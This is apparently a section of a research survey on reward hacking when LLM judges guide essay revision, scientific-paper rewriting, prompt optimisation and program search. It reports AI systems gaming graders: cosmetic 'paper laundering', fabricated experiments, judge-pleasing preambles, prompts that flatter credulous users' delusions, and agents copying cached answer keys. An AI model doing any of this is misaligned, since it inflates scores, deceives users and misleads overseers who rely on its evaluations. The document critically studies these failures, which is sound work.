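A judge's feedback can lead the editor directly to whatever the judge rewards. If the feedback is to use more vivid language, the next draft may add a flourish that the judge scores too highly, while best-of-n might need hundreds of draws to find one. Feedback can also identify a real fault that random sampling would rarely fix.

Revision usually has no acceptance test either. In most of the experiments below, each draft replaces the previous one even if it scores lower, so changes accumulate whether or not they help, though only in one text. Selection also doesn't inflate the final score, unless someone goes back and picks the highest-scoring draft.

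The number of revision rounds is the natural measure of optimization pressure. Like a generation count, it is comparable only within one experiment, because a round can mean rewording one sentence or doing nearly two hours of new research.

### Essays scored inside and outside the loop

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, used a judge's feedback to repeatedly revise 23 college application essays written by people. They say they were the first to find that the scores of a judge and human raters diverge over repeated revision when both grade the same goal by the same rubric. One OpenAI model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, was both author and judge, with different instructions for each role. The judge graded each draft from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail and style, and gave an overall score. The author model saw the scores and comments before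 each of five rewrites.

Three human annotators with humanities backgrounds graded every draft by the same rubric, and no annotator saw two drafts of the same essay. An outside judge also graded the drafts. It was the same model as the inside judge, but it saw only one essay at a time, without the conversation that produced it, and the author never saw its scores.

With GPT-3.5, the inside judge and the annotators gave the original essays about the same scores. Once editing began, the judge's scores rose well above the annotators' and then levelled off, while the annotators' scores fell at the last edit. Pan and colleagues plot the gap but don't state its size. Grammar was the only part of the rubric on which both the judge's and the annotators' scores kept rising. On the other parts, the annotators' scores levelled off after one edit or fell in the last few edits.

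One printed example, an essay about a student who leads a choral speaking team, shows that the judge's scores could change by two or three points with little or no change to the text. The first rewrite swapped phrases and added no new events, yet the score for detail rose from 5 to 8. The second added two closing sentences about the lessons of the experience, and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9. The third was identical to the second, so the drop in its detail score from 9 to 7 must have come from chance or from the longer conversation.

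### Why the outside judge is the key control

An inside judge can overrate a revised essay for two reasons. The essay may have features that the model overrates wherever it meets them, or the conversation may have raised the score, for example because the judge can see that the author followed its advice. Human ratings alone can't separate these. Let $\Delta I$, $\Delta O$ and $\Delta H$ be the changes since the original essay in the inside judge's, outside judge's and human scores. Then

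$$\Delta I-\Delta H=(\Delta I-\Delta O)+(\Delta O-\Delta H).$$

The first bracket measures the effect of the conversation, since both judges use the same model and score the same essay. The second measures how much more the new text raises the outside score than the human score. Suppose the inside score rises by 2.0 points, the outside score by 0.4 and the human score by 0.3. The inside score then rises 1.7 points more than the human score, with 1.6 of those points coming from the conversation and 0.1 from the text.

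When GPT-3.5 scored the essays outside the conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones, so most of the gap came from the conversation. In the reward-model experiments, the scorer stayed fixed while the outputs changed. Here the judge's weights stayed fixed, but its input grew every round, so it may have scored the same essay differently in round one and round five. An experimenter can address this by grading each draft in a fresh session, which is much simpler than building a better judge.

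Another explanation, from Pan and colleagues, is that the author and judge share blind spots because they are the same model, and so drift towards an essay that both misjudge. Shared blind spots may contribute to the inflation, but they can't explain why it largely disappeared without the conversation, since the outside judge was also the same model and should have had the same blind spots.

A second manipulation also suggests that the conversation history contributes to the gap. The author and the judge each saw either one or three earlier rounds, which gives four combinations and 92 series of drafts per model. With GPT-3.5, the gap was clear when both saw the same number of rounds, and it was larger with three than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant. Length alone can't explain this, because one of the two saw more text in the mismatched settings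 than when both saw one round. Pan and colleagues suggest that a growing shared history outweighs the instructions that keep the two roles separate. The evidence for this is modest because, with 23 essays per setting, a real gap could fail to reach significance.

GPT-4's inside scores also rose above the human scores in the middle rounds, but the human scores then climbed and the gap narrowed. An experimenter who stopped after two or three edits would have seen only the widening gap and might have attributed it to exploitation of the judge. Two models, both long superseded, are too few to show that stronger models are less prone to this problem.

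### Rewording scientific papers

The 2026 experiments on scientific papers used AI reviewers that read only the current draft. Because the reviewers saw no earlier conversation, any excess in their scores must come from the text or from chance.

The cheapest form of feedback-driven revision is a single rewrite. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model a paper's source file and an AI review of it, and asked the model to improve the paper. Each rewrite cost about $0.25. They tried four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models on 60 ICLR papers. The AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a 1–10 scale.

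They call this "paper laundering" and argue that it games the reviewers through style. The rewritten papers used more hedges such as "may" and more emphatic words such as "robust", and they resembled one another more than the originals did. Some edits changed more than style, mostly by adding interpretations that the paper's results didn't support. The word counts are good evidence that much of the editing was cosmetic, but they don't show whether the papers got better or worse. Nobody rated the rewritten versions, and clearer prose would be a small improvement. Each paper was also rewritten only once, so the experiment measures a single before-and-after change rather than a trend across repeated revisions.

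Hatzel and colleagues revised 984 papers over ten rounds, using Qwen3.6-35B as both reviewer and editor. In each round, the editor could make one edit of a listed type. In the constrained setting, it could make only superficial changes. The default setting neither forbade nor encouraged deeper changes, and in the adversarial setting the editor could invent results. The table shows the reviewer's scores before the first round and after the tenth, with the effect size in standard deviations.

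| Setting | Score fell | Score unchanged | Score rose | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 28% | 45% | 27% | −0.03 |
| Default | 25% | 44% | 31% | 0.07 |
| Adversarial | 28% | 36% | 36% | 0.10 |
| Constrained | 22% | 42% | 36% | 0.20 |

Constrained editing raised scores for 36% of papers, but 27% scored higher with no edits, because this reviewer is inconsistent. When the model reviewed each unchanged paper three times with the same prompt, its scores differed for 79% of papers. Much of the 36% is therefore not due to the editing. Compared with no edits, the share of papers whose scores rose was about 9 percentage points higher, and the share whose scores fell was about 6 points lower. Rejected papers gained more than accepted ones, with scores rising for 42% of rejected papers and falling for 19%.

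Allowing the editor to fabricate content helped less than cosmetic editing did. In this adversarial setting, the editor almost always added descriptions of experiments that nobody had run. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that these additions may have contradicted other parts of the paper, or that safety training may have kept the model from inventing more aggressively, but they tested neither explanation. They treat the adversarial gain as not significant. However, the percentages for this setting are consistent with a sample of 660 papers rather than the full 984, and an effect of the same size across all 984 would have been close to their significance threshold.

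The results give scores only for the start and end of the ten rounds, so they can't show whether scores peaked in between. They also include no gold score from people or a second model. The experiment shows that superficial edits can slightly raise the score given by the reviewer whose feedback prompted them.

### A partial check by people

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring quality in *LLM-REVal*. They had a DeepSeek model revise only the text of papers that an AI reviewer had scored below 6 out of 10. After one revision, the average score rose from 5.66 to 6.02 for 35 human-written papers and from 5.79 to 6.09 for 22 papers written by a language model. Some of this rise would probably have appeared if the papers had been rescored without revision, because papers chosen for their low scores include some that received harsh reviews by chance.

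Annotators then compared the 22 model-written papers with their revisions, one criticism at a time. They set aside 56 criticisms that no change of wording could resolve. Of the other 174, they judged that the revision had improved the paper on 81, or 47%. This is direct evidence that a judge's feedback can lead to real improvements in a text. These judgments are not a gold score for the whole paper, because the annotators looked only at the criticized passages and could have missed damage elsewhere. The papers were also unusual because a language model had predicted their experimental results instead of running the experiments.

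A further test by Li and colleagues suggests that much of the gain may come from style. They had a model polish human-written papers paragraph by paragraph while preserving the content. Polishing 40% of the text raised the average score from 5.69 to 5.94. That gain of 0.25 is more than two thirds of the 0.36 that human-written papers gained from revision guided by reviews, even though the polishing did not address any criticism.

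### Letting the editor run experiments

Many criticisms of a scientific paper call for new work rather than rewording, such as running a missing comparison. Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, let the editor change the paper's code, run experiments, search the literature and rewrite the manuscript, as long as it kept the paper's central contribution. They ran it for five rounds on each of 30 ICLR papers, 25 rejected and 5 borderline acceptances. A full run took about nine hours on one graphics processor and cost about $65.

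One revised paper concerns hidden triggers that make image models fail. The original measure of damage counted everything that went wrong when the trigger was present. The revision separates the attack's effect from the effect of the trigger covering a tenth of the image, which hurts even a model that nobody has tampered with. In one test, it splits a 76.4% loss of image quality into 30.4 percentage points from the covering and 46.0 from the attack. The AI reviewer praised this substantive correction but objected that the paper's perfect scores for detecting the attack rested on only 15 test cases.

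In the main condition, the original human reviews guided the first revision and the AI reviewer guided the other four. The AI reviewer's average score rose from 5.37 for the original papers to 6.53 for each paper's best revision, a gain of 1.16 points. Selection again inflates this gain, because the best revision is the one with the highest of five scores. Vats and colleagues print the round-by-round scores of ten randomly chosen papers, which have these averages.

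| Original | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Best round for each paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 6.6 |

These papers had gained 0.5 points by the last round, or 1.3 if each paper's best round is counted instead. Each paper's scores varied between rounds with a standard deviation of about 1. With that much noise, the highest of five scores for equally good drafts would average about 1.2 points above their mean. Luck can't explain the whole result, because average scores across all 30 papers also rose over the rounds. But the gain of 1.16 overstates the improvement in a typical final draft.

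### The independent reviewer and the fixed prompt

Vats and colleagues also scored every draft from the main condition with Stanford Reviewer, an automated reviewing service that was not used to guide the revisions. Its average score also rose over the rounds, from 5.50 for the originals to 6.15 for the best revisions. Among the ten printed papers, the score rose for seven, stayed the same for one and fell for two.

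The essay experiment used an identical judge without the conversation, which isolates the effect of the history. This outside reviewer is a different system, so it tests whether the gain extends beyond the reviewer that guided the work. The gain did extend to it, so a quirk of one reviewer is an unlikely explanation. Vats and colleagues conclude that the papers really improved, but the evidence doesn't establish this, because the low-effort rewrites by Baumann and colleagues also raised scores from several reviewing models.

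The smaller rise under Stanford Reviewer (0.65 points, against 1.16) doesn't measure exploitation either, because the two reviewers may use their scales differently and taking the best round raises the noisier score more.

A control condition tested whether the feedback mattered. The editor had the same tools, but every round gave it the same instruction to criticise and improve its own manuscript. Scores rose much less than with the AI reviewer's feedback. When the AI reviewer supplied the feedback from the first round onward, final scores nearly matched those in the main condition, so the initial human reviews weren't essential.

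The control shows that fresh criticism raises the scores given by the reviewer that writes it. Scores would rise if the criticism improved the papers or if it showed the editor what that reviewer scores highly. Stanford Reviewer could have helped distinguish these explanations, but Vats and colleagues didn't use it on the fixed-prompt papers.

The editor resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution (85%), such as missing baselines, thin evidence and unclear writing, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea (11%), such as a lack of novelty. If persuasive wording were enough to satisfy the reviewer, objections to novelty should have been easy to remove, but most survived to the final round. They seem to have been well founded, since 14 of them cited specific earlier work, and a manual check found that all 23 cited papers existed and were relevant. Part of the difference comes from the design,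 though, because the editor was told to leave the central contribution alone.

No human experts rated the revised papers, so we don't know whether experts would prefer them, whether the new experiments were sound, or whether the revisions introduced errors that both AI reviewers missed. The reviewer that guided the revisions read the manuscript but didn't audit the code, so it couldn't tell an accurately reported experiment from a misreported one. Expert ratings of 30 papers would give only a rough answer because expert reviewers agree so poorly, but an audit of the code and results would not depend on reviewers' taste.

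### Real work or new wording

The experiments differ most in what the editor could do about a criticism.

| Experiment | What the editor could change | Rounds | Score from the guiding judge | Human evidence on the revised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Wording of a personal essay | 5 | Rises, then levels off | Ratings fall at the last edit |
| Pan and colleagues, GPT-4 | Wording of a personal essay | 5 | Rises | Ratings lag, then catch up |
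| Baumann and colleagues | Text of a paper | 1 | Up 0.45 on average | None |
| Hatzel and colleagues, constrained | Wording and order | 10 | Small rise | None |
| Li and colleagues | Text of a paper | 1 in the scores above | Up 0.30 to 0.36 | 81 of 174 criticisms addressed |
| Vats and colleagues | Code, experiments and text | 5 | Up 1.16 at the best round | None |

The author model in the essay experiment could fix grammar, and human and judge scores for grammar rose together. It had no new facts about the applicant's life, so it could meet a request for more detail only with decoration or invention, and the two scores for detail diverged. The papers revised by Vats and colleagues show a similar split between faults that experiments could repair and faults that they couldn't. In both cases, the judge's score is easier to trust where the editor had a legitimate way to improve the text.

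You can't tell from the size of a score gain which kind of editing produced it. The ten papers with printed scores gained 0.5 points by their final round, after new experiments at $65 a paper. A single rewrite at $0.25 raised scores from other AI reviewers by 0.45 points on a scale of the same length. These figures come from different papers and reviewers, so they don't show that the two methods are equally effective. Comparing them fairly would require the same reviewer to guide two editors on the same papers, one able to run experiments and one limited to the text. The fixed-prompt control doesn't make this comparison, because it changed the feedback but not the editor's abilities.

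## Do Goodhart curves appear in prompt search?

The revision experiments changed one essay or paper at a time, whereas prompt search applies the same cycle of criticism and rewriting to an instruction that shapes every later answer. No published study of prompt search appears to plot both the judge's score and an independent gold score against the search budget. The closest plots show only the gold score, which rises or levels off. The other evidence is mostly before-and-after comparisons, some of which use rewards that researchers deliberately made exploitable.

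### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

GEPA, the optimiser from Agrawal and colleagues, splits the training tasks into a feedback set and a selection set, and scores the starting prompt on the selection set. It then repeats five steps until its budget runs out.

1. Pick a prompt from the pool, which at first holds only the starting prompt.
2. Run it on a small batch of feedback tasks, and keep the transcripts, the scores and any written comments from the scorer.
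3. Show all of this to a reflecting model, which works out what went wrong and writes a revised prompt.
4. Run the revised prompt on the same batch, and discard it unless the average score has gone up.
5. Score a prompt that passes on the whole selection set, and add it to the pool.

If the system contains several prompts, GEPA revises them in rotation. At the end, it returns the prompt with the highest average score on the selection set.

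The choice in step 1 keeps the pool diverse. Always revising the best prompt can trap a search in one line of small improvements, so GEPA finds the highest-scoring prompts on each selection task. It removes any that another prompt dominates, then draws a parent at random from the rest, favouring prompts that lead on more tasks. Suppose an LLM judge gives three prompts these scores on four tasks:

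| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

GEPA would revise A three quarters of the time and B one quarter, but never C, even though C has the same average as B. If B scored 9 only because it produces a phrase that the judge overrates, B still stays in the pool, and prompts revised from it can produce the same phrase. An exploit can therefore persist for many rounds before it affects the best average score. At each budget, a gold curve should measure the prompt that GEPA would return if it stopped there, which may not be the newest.

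### Where a judge can enter

GEPA needs a metric that scores each output from 0 to 1, and a feedback function that returns a score with an explanation, such as a compiler's error message for code. An LLM judge can fill both roles. Its scores determine which revisions pass the small batch, which prompts become parents and which prompt is finally selected, while the reflecting model uses its comments to decide what to change.

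The scores and the comments can come from different sources. Agrawal and colleagues note that people's written explanations can serve as feedback. To test whether the judge's comments make exploitation faster, an experimenter could run two searches scored by the same judge, one with the judge's comments and the other with comments from people.

### A prompt full of the judge's vocabulary

The clearest case of a prompt search exploiting an LLM judge comes from Wahi's field report, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, on several months of automated prompt optimisation in a commercial setting, mostly for contract review. For the compliance tasks, human reviewers had decided whether a clause broke a rule, marked the offending words and written their reason. Wahi's system scored the agent on all three. Programs could check the decision and the marked words, but an LLM judge decided whether the agent's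 reason matched the reviewer's.

This judge's pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0% while the agent's precision at finding defects stayed the same. The optimiser had changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of the terms the judge favoured. Wahi calls the gain "lexical camouflage".

The evidence that the judge erred is convincing, but the size of the false gain is uncertain because precision doesn't measure the quality of an explanation. Even much better explanations would leave precision unchanged if the agent still flagged the same clauses. The original pass rate may also have been too low. In another example from the same report, the rationale judge failed a correct explanation because it lacked a standard phrase. If that happened often, some of the rise from 23.1% came from correct explanations that now passed. People would have to rate the explanations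 from before and after the edit to separate this from false credit.

The compliance suites are also small, with at most 19 cases each. If both percentages come from one suite, 23.1% must be 3 of 13, and 80.0% must be 4 of 5, 8 of 10 or 12 of 15, so the two rates would cover different numbers of cases. A jump from 3 of 13 to 12 of 15 is still unlikely to be luck.

The case is a single before-and-after comparison, so it can't show a curve. But it fits one part of the early-exploitation prediction, because one kind of edit, applied to every answer, produced a very large rise in the judge's score.

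### Failures that a better judge would not have prevented

The field report describes eleven kinds of failure, and several of the most striking had nothing to do with a judge's mistakes.

| What happened | Effect on the score | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Agents found cached answer keys in their working folders and copied them | 100% on a contract suite, against 68.1% without file access | Leaked answers |
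| Faulty software labelled some rule-breaking clauses as acceptable | The optimiser deleted correct tax rules from the prompt to agree with the labels | Wrong labels |
| A rewrite replaced a grading rubric with a placeholder, and the software recorded a default score of 3 whenever it couldn't read the result | Average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, so the broken prompt won | Parser fallback |

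In all three cases, the search raised scores on a faulty measure, so they are examples of Goodhart's law in a broad sense. But a perfect LLM judge would not have prevented any of them, so counting them as evidence about judges would make judges look easier to exploit than the report shows.

The report also describes judge errors that no search is known to have exploited. For example, a judge gave 4 out of 5 to a software library that contained passwords and silently discarded errors, and it praised the error handling as defensive. An optimiser that rewrote code to raise this judge's scores could plausibly learn to produce code with these flaws, but nobody ran that experiment.

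### Luck, overfitting and the tuned judge

One of Wahi's runs includes a check on held-out tasks. It used the largest suite, which has 100 contract-editing tasks and an LLM judge that checks each output against a written requirement. The search used 81 of the tasks and held out 19. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the search tasks and 10.5 points on the held-out tasks, which Wahi regards as the report's only defensible evidence of generalisation. The held-out gain amounts to just two tasks, and rerunning an unchanged suite could move the result by one task. More importantly, the same judge scored both groups, so the result is some evidence against luck and overfitting but no evidence against exploitation of the judge.

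A second loop optimised the judge's prompt to match expert scores for code quality. After tuning on a small subset of code directories, the judge gave the same score as the experts 80% of the time. With the same prompt, it matched them on only 51.9% of the full set of 54 directories. Wahi treats the drop as overfitting. This also differs from exploiting a judge, because the search maximised agreement with fixed labels.

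Overfitting may not explain the whole drop. Engineers had scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to imitate them had labelled the other 39. The report gives the size of the tuning subset as 15 in one place and 10 in another. If the subset was the 15 directories the engineers scored, the judge matched 12 of those (80%) and 16 of the other 39 (41%). In that case, agreement was lower where the labels came from a model instead of engineers, and the figures can't separate the effect of overfitting from the effect of the change in labels.

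Rewriting the rubric did little to improve the judge. Over six versions, the judge matched 25, 24, 25, 24, 23 and 28 of the 54 labels. Only the last version, which made the judge write its reasons before its score, improved on the first. Wahi reports a gain of five labels by comparing it with the fifth version, but the gain over the original is three. Each version was run only once, so this is weak support for putting reasons first. Zhang and colleagues found that the opposite order was usually better when the judge supplied a training reward.

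The report comes from one author and one deployment, using models from one family. Most of its suites have fewer than 20 cases, each pass rate comes from a single run, and the systems aren't public. The report does show that in ordinary commercial work, a prompt search can find and use a judge's preference for certain words. How often this happens is unknown, because Wahi recorded failures as they turned up and didn't search for them systematically.

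### Exploits written in plain English

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) made exploitation easier to study by running GEPA on three deliberately flawed rewards. They tracked the proxy reward that GEPA maximised, a true reward for the behaviour they wanted, and how often the model used the exploit.

In Hinted MMLU, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint at a wrong answer, and the reward favoured following the hint. In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users described false or speculative beliefs. The reward favoured agreement only when a user's earlier conversations showed that they trusted AI advice without checking it. In Word Chain, the model linked words through common phrases (as in rock, roll, dice) and then had to criticise its own links. An LLM grader read both the chain and the criticism, so the model could lose reward by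 admitting that a link was weak.

Word Chain is the only one of the three environments in which the LLM grader is described as being exploited. The other two rewards were defined in a way that favoured the wrong behaviour. A scorer that applied the sycophancy reward perfectly would still give high scores for encouraging delusions, because the fault is in its instructions. In Word Chain, the grader was supposed to check the links but was swayed by the model's confident description of them.

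The exploits were easy to see in the optimised prompts. One prompt for Targeted Sycophancy told the model to look up how the user had treated earlier advice. If the user had consulted doctors or lawyers, the model was to treat them as a sceptic and say that there was no scientific evidence for their suspicion. If the user had followed advice "as-is", the model was to treat them as a believer, confirm their suspicion and cite security reports. A large majority of the prompts that caused frequent exploitation described the exploit. Models that learned to exploit the same rewards through reinforcement learning mentioned the exploit less consistently in their reasoning.

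Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the parts of the prompts that described the exploit. In general, the proxy reward fell, the true reward rose and the model used the exploit less. They also report that the edited prompts kept the legitimate gains from optimisation.

This deletion test is the best evidence that a prompt search can lower the gold score rather than just leave it flat. If removing some text lowers the proxy score and raises the gold score, then adding that text to the edited prompt raises the proxy and lowers gold, which is the pattern of overoptimisation. But the search never passed through the edited prompt, and it may have added good and bad instructions in the same rewrite. The gold score could therefore have risen throughout, but by less than it would have without the exploit. The experiments also don't show how readily a search finds exploits in ordinary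 judges, because the researchers built an exploit into these rewards.

### What the prompt leaves out

Deleting the instructions that openly encouraged an exploit didn't always eliminate the exploit. In Hinted MMLU, some hints looked like a script for grading the answer. The sentence "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made the model copy the script's answer more often, although it never mentions copying. In Targeted Sycophancy, advice to use words such as "quantum" and "surveillance" tended to make the model support the user's beliefs with pseudoscience. An experimenter can find many exploits by reading the winning prompt, but still needs a gold score because a prompt that looks harmless can encourage an exploit.

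The prompt may also contain nothing about an exploit that the model was already using. Before any optimisation, the model in an early version of Word Chain often skipped the self-criticism, so GEPA didn't need to add an instruction to skip it. Biddulph and Carroll had to strengthen the task's instructions before there was an exploit for the search to discover. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that an exploit can be present from the beginning. The change in the gap from baseline would then be close to zero even if the judge overrated every answer, so the starting gap needs reporting as well.

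In two of the three environments, no prompt earned as much proxy reward as reinforcement learning did, which gives some support to the prediction that prompt search has limited reach. However, part of the shortfall came from the search failing to find good prompts. When Biddulph and Carroll showed GEPA examples from a model trained by reinforcement learning on the same reward, its results improved, even when the examples left out that model's reasoning. A stronger proposer could therefore find exploits that a weaker one missed, even with the same judge and the same model following the prompt.

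### More correct answers and more suspicious prompts

An exploit can appear in a prompt search even when the gold score has risen a great deal. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) describes an optimiser that compares two prompts at a time. A judge reads the outputs of both, picks the better set and explains its choice, and another model call rewrites the losing prompt. The judge never sees the prompts, so a prompt can't win by containing a favourable description of itself.

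The PrefPO experiments used IFEval-Hard, a set of 148 requests with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum length. GPT-4o wrote the answers, and GPT-5 judged them and rewrote the prompts. With the original prompts, GPT-4o met all the requirements 39.9% of the time. After up to 15 rounds of rewriting, it met them all 82.4% of the time with PrefPO and 84.5% with TextGrad, an older optimiser that also uses a model's criticism to guide its edits.

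A separate judge, GPT-4.1, then checked for what Singhal and colleagues call prompt hacking, in which a prompt games the criteria instead of properly satisfying them. It flagged 37.2% of PrefPO's prompts and 85.8% of TextGrad's, even though TextGrad had a slightly higher gold score. Either GPT-4.1 flagged many harmless prompts or the programmatic checks missed the harm. Both are plausible, since a program that counts words can't detect whether the extra words are padding.

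The rise of more than 40 points counts against the idea that judge-guided prompt search usually makes work worse, but the test had limitations. Singhal and colleagues ran each candidate prompt 20 times and chose the first with a perfect pass rate or, if there was none, the one with the highest rate. They say the runs used no ground truth. But if the pass rate came from the same programmatic checks used as the gold standard, those checks chose the winner and the judge only guided the rewriting. The results also include only final rates, so they don't show whether accuracy peaked before the last round.

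On nine reasoning tasks with known answers, Singhal and colleagues also ran PrefPO with and without the answers to the training questions. It did about as well without them on six of the nine. This comparison is close to Wang's control in training, a matched run with a correct reward. It again tests mainly how well the judge guides the search, because PrefPO returns the prompt with the best validation accuracy whenever a validation set exists.

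### Does the advantage survive other judges?

In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025) let the judge choose the winner too. Their optimiser, PDO, runs duels in which two prompts produce answers to the same question and a judge picks the better answer without seeing a reference answer. PDO ranks each prompt by how many others it beats more than half the time. To save judge calls, it concentrates on duels between strong prompts whose order is still uncertain. Every few rounds, it writes variations on the leading prompts.

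One Llama 3.3 model wrote the prompts, judged the duels and gave the final scores on MS MARCO, a set of real search queries with human-written answers. To check for favouritism, Wu and colleagues took ten prompts from PDO and ten from SPO, a simpler optimiser that keeps a rewrite if the judge prefers its outputs. They saved the answers these prompts produced and had models from other families score them from 1 to 5 against the reference answers.

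| Scorer | PDO | SPO | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (also the search judge) | 4.68 | 4.50 | 0.18 |
| Mistral-Large | 4.61 | 4.49 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 4.60 | 4.41 | 0.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.45 | 4.25 | 0.20 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4.58 | 4.49 | 0.09 |

PDO stayed ahead under every scorer. Its average margin under the four outside models was 0.15, so most of the original advantage remained and is unlikely to be due to a peculiarity of Llama 3.3. These scorers also had the reference answers, which should make them less likely to score a confident but wrong reply highly.

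The comparison is much weaker evidence of whether either optimiser exploited the judge, because both searched against an LLM judge. Suppose PDO's prompts are worth 4.2 and SPO's 4.0, and both have picked up a style that raises scores by 0.4. The scores are then 4.6 and 4.4, so the margin of 0.2 is correct even though both scores are inflated. An outside judge would give the same margin whether it rewarded or penalised the style, because both scores would shift by the same amount.

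Both optimisers scored lower under every outside model than under Llama 3.3, by an average of 0.12 for PDO and 0.09 for SPO. The gap could come from inflated Llama 3.3 scores or from stricter grading by the outside models. Scoring the unoptimised prompt with all five models would help distinguish the two, since a stricter grader would give that prompt lower scores too.

A small human check has the same limitation. Ten student volunteers compared PDO's and SPO's answers to 20 questions, without knowing which was which. On average, 87% of them preferred the answer that Llama 3.3 had scored higher. Wu and colleagues chose only questions on which Llama 3.3 had scored the two answers differently, so the check supports its ranking on such questions but can't detect a fault that both answers share.

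### Accuracy as the duels continue

The same work contains the closest thing to a gold curve for prompt search under an LLM judge. Wu and colleagues used multiple-choice reasoning tasks, where accuracy doesn't depend on a judge. For each task, they fixed a pool of 20 prompts and ranked them by true accuracy. After each round of duels, they recorded the true rank of the prompt that ranked first based on the judge's verdicts.

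| Task | How often the judge picks the right answer when two prompts disagree | True rank of the judge's leader |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking seven shuffled objects | 89% | Improves to 2nd |
| Web of Lies (who is telling the truth) | 85% | Improves to between 2nd and 3rd |
| Identifying geometric shapes | 59% | Stays between 6th and 8th |

With a simulated judge that always preferred the more accurate prompt, the search found the best one by the fourth round. On the geometry task, the real judge was only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and more duels didn't help. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the judge, it picked the right answer 87% of the time, and PDO found better prompts for the task.

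None of these curves falls, but the design makes a fall unlikely. The pool is fixed at 20 prompts, so extra duels make the search more certain which prompt the judge prefers, but they can't select more strongly than best-of-20. A flat line at 6th to 8th place may only mean that the search had already found that prompt.

Writing new prompts during the search adds optimisation pressure. In another comparison, Wu and colleagues replaced the ten lowest-ranked prompts with variations on the highest-ranked one after rounds 10 and 20, so the search considered 40 prompts instead of 20. Averaged over ten runs, the accuracy of the final prompt was higher on 12 of 16 tasks and lower by less than one point on the other four. The gain was statistically significant on eight tasks, but on only two after a strict correction for testing 16 tasks. Doubling the number of candidates raised accuracy by 1.8 points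 on average, with no sign of overoptimisation at this scale. But 40 candidates is a short search, and the variations stayed close to prompts that were already doing well.

### How much did the judge lose?

Wu and colleagues also used accuracy on labelled development questions to select a candidate from the same pools, which shows how much improvement was available. The table compares test accuracy on five of the tasks.

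| Task | No added prompt | Judge picks the prompt | Labels pick the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric shapes | 43.4% | 59.8% | 71.2% |
| Web of Lies | 76.6% | 94.2% | 97.9% |
| Tracking five objects | 69.5% | 79.6% | 84.7% |
| Choosing the translation error | 69.8% | 68.1% | 69.5% |
| Ordering seven objects | 73.9% | 71.1% | 73.3% |

On the first three, the judge found most of the available improvement. Even the poor geometry judge gained 16 of a possible 28 points, because a small advantage on each question adds up over many duels.

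In the last two rows, the prompt that the judge picked did 1.7 and 2.8 points worse than no added prompt. These results come closest to showing a fall in the gold score, but they are weak evidence. The differences are small for ten runs, and among 16 tasks a couple could easily fall below the baseline by chance. The prompts picked with labels didn't beat the baseline either, so the pools held little improvement to find. The judge also ranked the winner against the other candidates, which doesn't show that it preferred the winner to no added prompt.

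These tasks also let style influence the judge's verdicts. When two prompts led to the same answer, the judge chose between them on the quality of their reasoning. If two prompts are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, they disagree on only 18% of questions. The judge would decide the other 82% on reasoning. Wu and colleagues tried giving those verdicts less weight by splitting each point 0.7 to 0.3 instead of awarding it all to the winner. The search then generally found more accurate prompts, and found them sooner, which suggests that the judge's assessment of reasoning was a poorer guide than correctness. As prompts improve, they disagree less often, so a longer search would depend increasingly on that assessment.

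## Do Goodhart curves appear in program search?

The best-documented exploits in program search involve evaluators that run the code and compute a score, with no LLM judge. These exploits tend to appear as a sudden jump within one run. When an LLM judge selects the programs, the evidence consists of before-and-after scores, some of them from the judge itself.

### How a program search runs

In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for programs that save memory when a language model reads a long prompt. The model stores intermediate results for every token of the prompt, and the program decides which to delete. They used OpenEvolve, an open-source tool with a typical search loop.

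OpenEvolve keeps a store of programs, which at first holds only a starting program. Each round, it picks a parent from the store, usually one with a high score. A language model reads the parent's code, along with a few other stored programs, and proposes an edit. The evaluator checks the edited program for valid syntax, then tests it on a small part of a benchmark and, if it does well enough, on a larger part. The score determines whether the program enters the store, where it can become a parent. When the budget runs out, the search returns the program with the highest score.

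In OpenEvolve, a program's survival depends partly on local competition. The tool divides its store into islands, which are separate populations that occasionally exchange programs, and sorts each island's programs into cells by length and by how much their code differs from the rest. A new program only has to beat the one in its own cell. This preserves variety, but it also lets an exploit survive in one cell long before it leads the whole search. According to *Let the Barbarians In* by Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), ShinkaEvolve preserves variety differently, by favouring parents that are unusual or have few descendants.

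An executable evaluator runs the program and uses a formula to score the result, for example on accuracy or running time. When it fails, it is typically because a rule is missing. An LLM judge reads the program or its output and rates its quality, so superficial features can also affect the score. A judge that reads only the code may miss a bug that running it would reveal, and one that reads only the output can't distinguish a calculated answer from a hard-coded one.

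### An LLM judge as the fitness function

*Evolution without an Oracle* leaves selection entirely to an LLM judge. In Zhao and colleagues' system, MADE, one model first splits the user's request into yes-or-no requirements, such as whether a chart has a title. GPT-4.1 nano writes four candidate solutions, and GPT-4o, the judge, marks each requirement as met or unmet. A candidate's fitness is the share of requirements it meets. The best candidates survive unchanged, while GPT-4.1 nano revises the top half in response to the judge's comments. After at most three rounds, MADE returns the fittest candidate.

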